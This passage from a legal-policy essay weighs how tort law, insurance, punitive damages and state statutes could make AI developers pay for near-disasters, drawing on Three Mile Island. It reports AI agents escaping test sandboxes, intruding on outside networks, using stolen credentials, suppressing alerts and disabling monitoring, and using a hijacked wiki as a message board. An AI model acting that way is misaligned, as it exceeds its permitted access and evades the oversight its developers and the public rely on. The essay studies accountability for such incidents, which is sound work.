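After a contained near-disaster, the developer is the only party with a direct loss. If a supplier's faulty software let the model out of its sandbox, the developer could sue the supplier, as Three Mile Island's owner, GPU, sued the designer of its reactor. The developer's contract with the supplier would probably determine how much it could recover. Shareholders might sue if the developer had misled them about its safeguards, but their claim would be for the fall in the value of their shares.

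The public has no claim for damages. Even if the developer was extremely reckless and would have failed any version of the Hand formula, no member of the public can show an injury. In federal court, a resident would lack standing, like the driver in Justice Kavanaugh's example who was endangered by a reckless motorist but got home safely. Someone who first heard about the danger months after it had passed could not rely on distress either. Without an injury, there would be no question of causation and no compensatory award to which a court could attach punitive damages.

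A state can still sue without an injured plaintiff. California's suit does not need one because Bonta is enforcing consumer law and asking a court to end a public nuisance. A Pennsylvania nuisance claim over Three Mile Island failed because the federal government had exclusive control over nuclear safety. No federal agency has such control over AI, so OpenAI cannot rely on the same defence.

The nuisance claim also suits AI testing better than it suited a wrecked reactor. A developer runs dangerous tests repeatedly, so a court can order it to run the next ones more safely. Bonta still has to show that the tests interfere with a right the public shares. A laboratory incident that affected nobody is weak evidence of that, but the Hugging Face intrusion is more concrete.

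The size of the civil penalties depends on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Counting each of 80 incidents as one violation would bring the total to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each deceived customer as a separate violation, and a million deceived customers would mean $2.5 billion from each defendant. A developer might then owe far more for misleading people about a near-disaster than for the near-disaster itself. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

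The Commission's planned investigations would not require an injured person either. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside European law.

All of these claims depend on somebody finding out about the incident. California's law on the most advanced AI models requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, but KQED reports that this covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests but disclosed only 27 incidents to the public. At Three Mile Island, other people's instruments detected the escaping gas, but there may be no outside evidence of an incident involving a model that stays in the laboratory.

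### A warning makes hospitals shut down

In the last case, a developer discovers that an escaped agent may have reached the company that supplies scheduling software to 200 hospitals. The developer warns the hospitals, and they disconnect the software for three days, cancel surgeries and pay staff overtime. Technicians later find that the agent got into the supplier's network but never reached a hospital. The hospitals lose $50 million in total.

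This case is the most like the evacuation around Three Mile Island, because people took a sensible but expensive precaution against a danger that never reached them. The hospitals' losses are purely economic because the agent did not touch their systems. California law is no more favorable to such claims than Pennsylvania law. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court refused to let businesses sue in negligence for income they lost when a huge gas leak drove local residents from their homes.

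A hospital might have a better claim if the agent had left something on the hospital's computers, because it could then argue that its own property had been unusable. The Pennsylvania townships made a similar argument about radioactive material in their buildings. A hospital that buys services directly from the developer could sue under its contract, though software contracts usually limit what the supplier owes.

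Anthropic's customers faced a related situation in June 2026 when the company cut off everyone's access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*. Anthropic was responding to a U.S. government letter about foreign nationals' access that cited national security but gave no details. The models had not damaged customers' property, so a bank using Mythos to look for weaknesses in its systems would have lost only time and money. It would also have had to consider whether to blame the government's order or Anthropic's decision to cut off other users as well as foreign nationals.

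The same causation issue arises in the hospital case, because the hospitals chose to disconnect. They would have a good argument for causation if a government agency had advised them to disconnect, and a weaker one if they had acted on a rumour. The insurers distinguished between evacuees in much the same way in 1979.

Patients whose operations the hospitals cancelled may have the strongest claims, because bodily injury is not pure economic loss. But they would face the same difficulty proving causation that defeated the radiation plaintiffs. Suppose the delay raised the risk of death for one group of patients from 10 to 13 per cent. The probability that it caused any particular death is then only 3 in 13, or 23 per cent. A patient whose appendix burst on the second day could have much stronger proof that the delay caused the injury.

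Breach is complicated here because the developer may have been careless in letting the agent escape but was right to warn the hospitals. If courts made it pay for every shutdown that followed a warning, it would have a reason to keep quiet next time. The rule against recovering pure economic loss removes most of that incentive, but leaves the hospitals to bear their own financial losses. AI has no equivalent of the insurance pools that quickly paid some of the 1979 evacuees.

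### What the logs can prove

Victims of an AI agent may have much better evidence than the Three Mile Island plaintiffs had of their doses. Even a dosimeter could not have linked a release of xenon to one person's tumour. But AI companies usually keep logs of what their models do in tests, including transcripts of the models' written reasoning and each action they take. A log can link one agent to one computer at a particular minute.

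Anthropic's searches show that logs can reveal intrusions that would otherwise go unnoticed, though a search can easily miss some. At least two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Anthropic had found the intrusions by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but it acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the search overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

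For seven months, the developer had the only good evidence of an intrusion without knowing it. It found the evidence because it was preparing records for an outsider. A victim who has not noticed an intrusion has no reason to ask a court for the logs.

Even victims who know about the incident may struggle to get the developer's records. According to the California complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and has published detailed reports. A private plaintiff with a valid claim could demand documents through the court, but would probably have less money and power than an attorney general. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes this imbalance as a general problem with AI claims and notes that some recent reforms and proposals shift part of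 the burden of proof to developers.

The agents may also interfere with the evidence, whereas a radioactive gas can drift between monitors but cannot turn them off. Bonta's complaint cites an October report by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal what it had done in the four intrusions.

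Still, the freight company is much better placed to prove its case than the people who lived near the reactor. It runs its own network and can keep its own logs, as Hugging Face evidently did. If a developer has destroyed its records, a judge can also tell the jury to assume that the missing records would have helped the other side.

Logs also let researchers repeat the event, which nobody could do in 1979. The Kemeny Commission could only calculate how else the accident might have gone. Anthropic has already altered the transcript of one intrusion to make it clearer to the model that its targets were real, and the model still took offensive actions. Researchers could use the same method to estimate how often a near-disaster would have become a disaster. For example, if the British institute's 43 runs were independent, the 9 harmful runs would suggest a true rate of harm between about 11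 and 35 per cent.

That is far more precise than any probability the residents near Three Mile Island could have offered, and it would help a court apply the Hand formula. But it has limits, because the developer controls the model and the model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test. Rerunning the agent also does not show how the outside world would have responded, so a court might learn that an agent would have tried to close the ports in a fifth of cases without learning how often it would have succeeded.

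### Harm that appears later

Deleted files and a failed booking system are obvious at once, but harm from stolen data, like harm from radiation, may appear years later and have several possible causes. Suppose somebody commits fraud in 2029 using the details of one of the freight company's customers. If criminals had also stolen those details in three earlier hacks, and each of the four thefts is equally likely to be the source, there is a 25 per cent chance that the agent's theft led to the fraud.

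In practice it would probably be lower. A criminal copies data to use or sell it, whereas an agent in a test copies it to find an answer, and the copy may go no further than the developer's own records. The customers could reasonably demand that the developer delete everything, but they would have little reason to expect fraud unless the data had leaked again.

Stolen credentials are more worrying, because anyone who obtains them can get back in. In one of the July cases, software that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that Claude did not know existed, and Claude used credentials it took there to reach more of the company's systems. The owners of the other systems may need to pay for checks even if they find nothing. A claim for that expense would resemble one for medical monitoring, except that the check is quick and gives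 a clear answer.

Late discovery also makes filing deadlines important. A court that counted the deadline from the day of the intrusion would penalise victims for not noticing something the developer had also missed. The discovery rule, which gave the cancer plaintiffs more time, would be equally sensible here.

### Whether nuclear power is the right comparison

Kierans and colleagues call nuclear energy the "most direct parallel" among the four industries they examine. They argue that both nuclear and AI companies could cause more harm than any industry could pay for, so people should settle who is liable before it happens. Trout (2024) likewise argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that AI appears to pose risks as large and uncertain as nuclear power did when it was new. Trout's proposal covers events that caused catastrophic losses and events that "easily could have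 caused" them. The NRC's test for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence left out the second kind in 1980.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor has objected to comparing AI with nuclear technology. According to Kierans and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons involve centralised control, clear physical constraints and distinct catastrophic events, none of which applies to AI. They reply that they are comparing AI with power stations rather than weapons. This only partly answers him, because a power station also has an operator in charge, a physical limit on what it can release, and accidents that begin at a particular time and place.

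Tran makes the contrast more systematically, classing reactor accidents as fairly simple risks with long-lasting effects. AI harms vary much more, from those with one obvious victim to those that spread through many companies and countries. Tran thinks lawmakers can borrow ideas from nuclear liability but doesn't think one model will fit every kind of AI harm.

An AI incident may have no fixed site, which is a practical problem for plaintiffs. Judge Rambo could define the Three Mile Island classes using a 25-mile radius around the reactor, but an AI agent's victims may have only weak passwords in common. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board, leaving about 18,000 posts (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The wiki's owner would first have to work out whether to sue in Germany or the United States, and under which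 country's law. The Three Mile Island plaintiffs had a long fight over which court should hear them, even though their claims arose from one accident in one state.

For the freight company, an ordinary hacking case is a better guide than a nuclear one, because the losses are immediate and the evidence is digital. Three Mile Island is a much more useful comparison for the hospitals, which spent money to avoid a danger that never reached them. It is also useful for the laboratory incident, although the reactor's neighbours had the advantage of knowing that something had gone wrong.

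## Proposals to make near-disasters costly to AI developers

Under existing law, the freight company would probably recover about $1 million, the hospitals that disconnected their software would probably recover nothing, and nobody outside the developer would have a claim over the laboratory incident. The developer pays at most for the harm it caused, which may be a tiny fraction of the harm it risked. Several proposals would make it pay for more of that risk, either through insurance and fees before an accident or through larger damages in the few lawsuits that succeed. Safety laws would let officials act when nobody can sue.

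### Compulsory insurance with one party liable

Trout, whose 2024 paper compared AI with early nuclear power, proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer of the model would be liable, as under the international nuclear treaties, and it would be liable even if it had not been careless. Developers would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap what they could owe. Trout suggests a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less work without making them more careful.

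One argument for compulsory insurance is that a company has little reason to fear a judgment it could never pay. Another is that the most successful developers may also be the ones that most underestimate the danger. With insurance, developers would pay premiums now for liability they might incur later.

Under these rules, the freight company would not have to prove carelessness or work out whether to blame the developer or the firm that ran the test. The hospitals' claim would depend on whether the law covered money spent on precautions, as the amended Price-Anderson Act does for evacuations. The developer would still owe no damages for the laboratory incident, because even strict liability compensates only people who have suffered harm.

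Geistfeld warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could greatly increase total insurance costs, because developers' insurance would often pay for injuries that victims' own health insurance already covers.

Trout's rules cover near-disasters through the words "easily could have," but a legislature could still exclude such events when it wrote the detailed test. The NRC's test for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence measured only what happened outside the plant. Trout leaves the criteria open and lists some possibilities, including a monetary threshold, particular technical failures, and harm to critical infrastructure. A legislature that chose only the monetary threshold would repeat the NRC's mistake of excluding near-disasters.

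The legal test for nuclear accidents also required an accident to meet both of its conditions. A test for AI incidents should require only one of several conditions, including at least one that investigators can check inside the developer's own systems. For example, they could establish from logs that an agent had disabled its monitor or gained control of a port's equipment. Proving that the agent "easily could have" caused a catastrophe would be much harder, since even the Kemeny Commission could not put a probability on a worse accident.

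A generous test would still excuse claimants only from proving fault, which was not what defeated the injury plaintiffs at Three Mile Island.

### Whether insurers would make developers safer

A near-disaster with no victims could still cost a developer money by raising its insurance premium. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $2 billion and puts the chance of a full payout at 1 in 1,000 a year, an expected cost of $2 million a year. The insurer then learns that a model nearly escaped and raises its estimate to 1 in 100. The expected cost is now $20 million a year, so the annual premium should be at least $18 million higher until the developer fixes the problem. This is the best argument for using insurance to discourage near-disasters, but it assumes that the insurer covers catastrophes, hears about the incident and can estimate how much to raise the premium.

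Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance improves safety only when the insurer's inspections, conditions and pricing more than make up for this. Trout expects the most improvement for catastrophes that harm outsiders, since customers already punish companies for everyday product failures.

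The 2025 paper compares a worse and a better way of making insurance compulsory. Under the worse one, many AI companies would need about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Under the better one, only the few leading developers would need insurance. They would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and could not get it from their own subsidiaries.

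Insurers probably would not sell that much voluntarily. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects insurers to charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and expects cover much above $500 million to be scarce. At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. The government would therefore have to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten that if they refused, it would make the insurance industry set up a joint pool.

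Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, which did not fund the research. The paper includes some evidence that weakens its own case. American Nuclear Insurers already covered reactor operators' liability when the accident happened in 1979. A single insurer might also prefer an industry with low standards if courts judged a company's carelessness by what other companies do. Trout therefore wants strict liability alongside the insurance.

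Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Given the record of cyber insurance, they doubt that insurers can price the risk of an individual AI company. Trout replies that an insurer can still refuse cover unless a developer adopts specific safeguards, and can set a rough price based on the size of the business and the industries it serves. These measures would help with safety in general, but a premium based only on size and industry would not rise after a near-disaster.

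The present market is far from the better version. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements, which may differ from what they would pay. The clearest new problem it found was that a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from many policyholders at once, as would happen on a small scale if two hundred hospitals shut down the same software.

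*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. It says catastrophic risks may need a mutual insurer, special liability rules and government support. It also recommends that insurers require a technical investigation before settling a major claim, and that policies require developers to record near misses. Without the second requirement, an insurer would not learn about a model that staff stopped inside the laboratory, because there would be no claim.

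Insurance also depends on liability. The Institute for Law & AI's comments in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) make this point to California's policymakers, who had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose. If nobody could ever win damages from a developer, a liability insurer would have no reason to charge the developer for a near-disaster.

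A related proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI companies jointly pay any damages that one of them could not afford, with riskier companies paying larger shares. Like reactor owners' payments under the Price-Anderson Act, these payments would not be due after a near-disaster. But a company that might have to pay for a rival's catastrophe would have good reason to complain about the rival's unsafe tests.

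### Punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen

The law professor Gabriel Weil starts from the same problem, that some disasters would be too large for anyone to pay for. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for them early, through punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller harms. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug tricks or pressures patients into taking part, and some become ill and sue. The company could not have been confident beforehand that the system would do nothing worse, and it was lucky that the system showed its faults in this way.

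In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the award to each plaintiff is:

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

*N* is the expected cost of harms too large to compensate, based on what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. *C<sub>P</sub>* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total expected harm for which people could recover compensation.

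*E<sub>P</sub>* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent. *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of this measure across all compensable harm.

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $100 million. It escapes and does $1 million of damage to a freight company. It also makes billing mistakes that cost other people $4 million. Preventing escapes would do much more to prevent the catastrophe than correcting the bills, so the freight company's *E<sub>P</sub>* is 1 and the billing victims' is 0.25. The average, weighted by the size of the losses, is 0.4.

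| | Freight company | Billing victims |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $1 million | $4 million |
| Share of compensable harm | 20% | 80% |
| Connection to the catastrophe, relative to the average | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Punitive damages | $50 million | $50 million |
| Punitive damages as a multiple of compensation | 50 | 12.5 |

The punitive damages add up to $100 million, exactly the expected cost of the catastrophe. A developer that expected to pay them on top of the $5 million in compensation would have a financial reason to spend $50 million on removing the catastrophic risk. The compensation alone would be too small to justify that spending.

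Under the formula, a near-disaster that caused very little provable injury can still lead to a large award, depending on how a court reads *C<sub>T</sub>*. Weil defines *C<sub>T</sub>* as expected harm, but suggests that in practice a jury could use the harm the system actually did before its developer withdrew it. Suppose the agent's only victim is a police department that wasted $1,000 of staff time. The department would receive the whole $100 million if the jury used actual harm, but $20,000 if it used expected harm of $5 million.

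Some near-disasters would add nothing to *N* because the harm they threatened was too small. In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that insurance policies seemed to stop at about $10 billion, although his article used a threshold of $1 trillion. A narrowly avoided $2 billion port closure would fall below both figures.

### The objections to Weil's proposal

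A lawsuit needs an injured plaintiff, so a developer would pay nothing for the laboratory incident. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his proposal would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller warnings. But he told AXRP that the rule could succeed without anybody ever paying, because companies only need to expect such lawsuits. He also worries that companies might eliminate the small harms that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely.

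Weil's *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* offers a partial answer by adding compulsory insurance that increases with a system's dangerous abilities. An insurer might then restrain a developer that did not expect to face a lawsuit. Weil was still recommending this combination in February 2026, according to an event notice from Harvard College (2026).

The reply about expectations is reasonable for companies deciding whether to release a product, since they cannot know where it will fail. It is weaker for laboratory tests, because a developer that expects to contain its failures would expect few lawsuits, even if it had contained earlier failures only by luck.

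Juries would also have to estimate very small probabilities. The punitive damages would total $1 billion if the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, but $10 million if it were 1 in a million. Weil answers that jurors already put figures on pain and suffering, and that their errors would matter little if they were right on average. Experts could test whether a model was capable of a particular kind of catastrophe and how likely it was to attempt one. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that every policy on AI risk depends on such estimates, even if its supporters never state them.

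The last reply works well against people who would prefer regulation, because a regulator would have to guess too. But a regulator's guess does not have to survive a Daubert hearing. Most of the Three Mile Island dose experts failed at that stage, although they at least had trees, blood and weather records to examine. An expert who testified to a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe would have to explain where the number came from.

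The constitutional objection is the most serious. The Supreme Court usually limits punitive damages to nine times the compensation, which would allow at most $45 million in the example, less than half of the catastrophe's expected cost. Punitive damages also currently require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. He thinks judges are unlikely to make the necessary changes, so he looks to legislatures. A state could abolish the recklessness requirement, and he argues that a clear statute would do much to give companies the fair warning that due process requires.

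Fair warning would not overcome the Court's rule against punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and almost all of *N* is harm that such people might have suffered. A statute might survive, but that can't be relied on.

### A fee that needs no lawsuit

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that damages this unpredictable could lead companies to spend money on lawyers instead of safety. It proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, and that the government in return cover disasters that no insurer could. In the example, the fee would be about $100 million whether or not the agent injured anybody.

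The fee would depend on a regular survey of experts, including the developers, about how likely various disasters were. The government would pay respondents more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. In theory, each respondent earns the most by answering honestly if most of the others do. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so the government could ignore that developer's answer when setting its fee.

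A fee of this kind works better than damages for a laboratory incident. Once experts heard that a model had nearly escaped, they would presumably give higher risk estimates in the next survey, and the developer would pay more for its next training run. The fee also avoids a weakness of the nuclear scheme. The government charged each plant according to its maximum power output, which, as Trout points out, gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely.

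The method needs more testing, as Trout admits, and experts cannot respond to an incident they have not heard about. Tran objects more broadly that government support could leave taxpayers covering a private industry's risks without a clear public benefit. The fee meets this objection only if it is high enough to keep the public from subsidising those risks.

### State laws on reporting and audits

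California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

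Regulators can enforce a duty to publish a framework or admit an auditor even if nobody is hurt. Duties to report incidents are often narrower. SB 53's reporting duty mostly covers actual harm, but it includes one type of near-disaster. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it is exempt, so a developer could argue that it need not report many laboratory incidents.

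These laws do little for private plaintiffs. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53, and the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 expressly created no private right to sue. Plaintiffs can usually still cite a broken safety rule as evidence in an ordinary negligence case, but they must have suffered an injury to bring one.

The state laws currently do more to reveal near-disasters than to make developers pay for them, partly because the fines are small. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million and does not focus on liability, unlike an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed. A $1 million fine is 1 per cent of the $100 million risk in the example. However dangerous its test was, a developer can avoid the fine by following its published framework and reporting on time.

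Reporting and liability can also conflict. Trout and colleagues warn that companies may hide an investigation's findings because a plaintiff could use them to prove negligence. They recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, an anonymous database for voluntary reports, and changes to the rules on what evidence plaintiffs can demand. If those rules became too restrictive, the freight company could lose the evidence it needs. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the developer's own analysis but keep the original logs available.

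### How inspection changed nuclear safety

After 1979 both the government and the industry inspected nuclear plants more closely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public summary of the accident lists stricter requirements for equipment, operator training and emergency planning. Plants must notify the agency immediately of significant events, and at least two of its inspectors work full-time at each plant.

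The companies founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because, Trout explains, they had realised that one company's accident could ruin all their reputations. INPO inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice, relying mainly on peer pressure. Its inspections also affect what plants pay to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures only INPO members. When one company ignored its warnings, INPO passed them to the company's board and the NRC, and two top executives lost their jobs.

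Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but gives the NRC part of the credit. INPO could persuade companies partly because the NRC could revoke a licence or impose stricter rules. Since both changed at about the same time, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Fear of public anger led the nuclear industry to inspect itself, but a shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. GPU's lawsuit against Babcock & Wilcox had begun to reveal damaging information about the operator and the reactor's designer. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle in 1983 to avoid more bad publicity. The settlement ended a trial that might have taught outsiders a great deal.

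AI companies have a similar interest in preventing one another's accidents, but they would find it harder to cooperate. Most American electric utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so they lost few customers by sharing safety lessons, whereas AI developers compete intensely. No federal agency can yet revoke a licence to develop advanced AI, so an industry inspector would have weaker government backing than INPO had.

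Inspections can also become a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research showing that Japanese nuclear companies followed formal procedures but overlooked uncomfortable information before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Illinois's auditors could make the same mistake if they only checked that a developer had the right documents. Good inspectors could find the faults behind the laboratory incident without waiting for a victim, but they would not compensate the freight company or the hospitals.

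### Federal liability and state negligence law

The proposed federal SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

If the liability clause applies without proof of carelessness, the freight company would have a much easier case. The hospitals might still lose, because the agent never acted against them. The laboratory incident would involve no third party, but the evaluators could do more about it, since they would be there when it happened.

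Federal rules could also weaken state negligence law. In the AXRP interview, Weil warned that judges sometimes decide that regulation has replaced the right to sue under state law, even if the legislature did not say so. He recommends a savings clause, which states that the new rules do not affect existing claims. Transformer reports that the SAFE AI Act and the two other main federal proposals would not override stronger state laws. A bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress would have overridden some of them, but The Next Web reported in October that the company planned to rewrite that wording.

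A clause preserving state law may not be enough to keep a state's standard of care in force. The Price-Anderson Act largely preserved state law, but the Third Circuit still applied a federal standard of care to the Three Mile Island plaintiffs' claims. A savings clause for AI should therefore provide that a developer can comply with every federal rule and still be negligent. Otherwise a court could treat a federal testing standard as the developer's entire duty, and a jury would never consider whether a cheap extra precaution could have prevented an AI system's escape.
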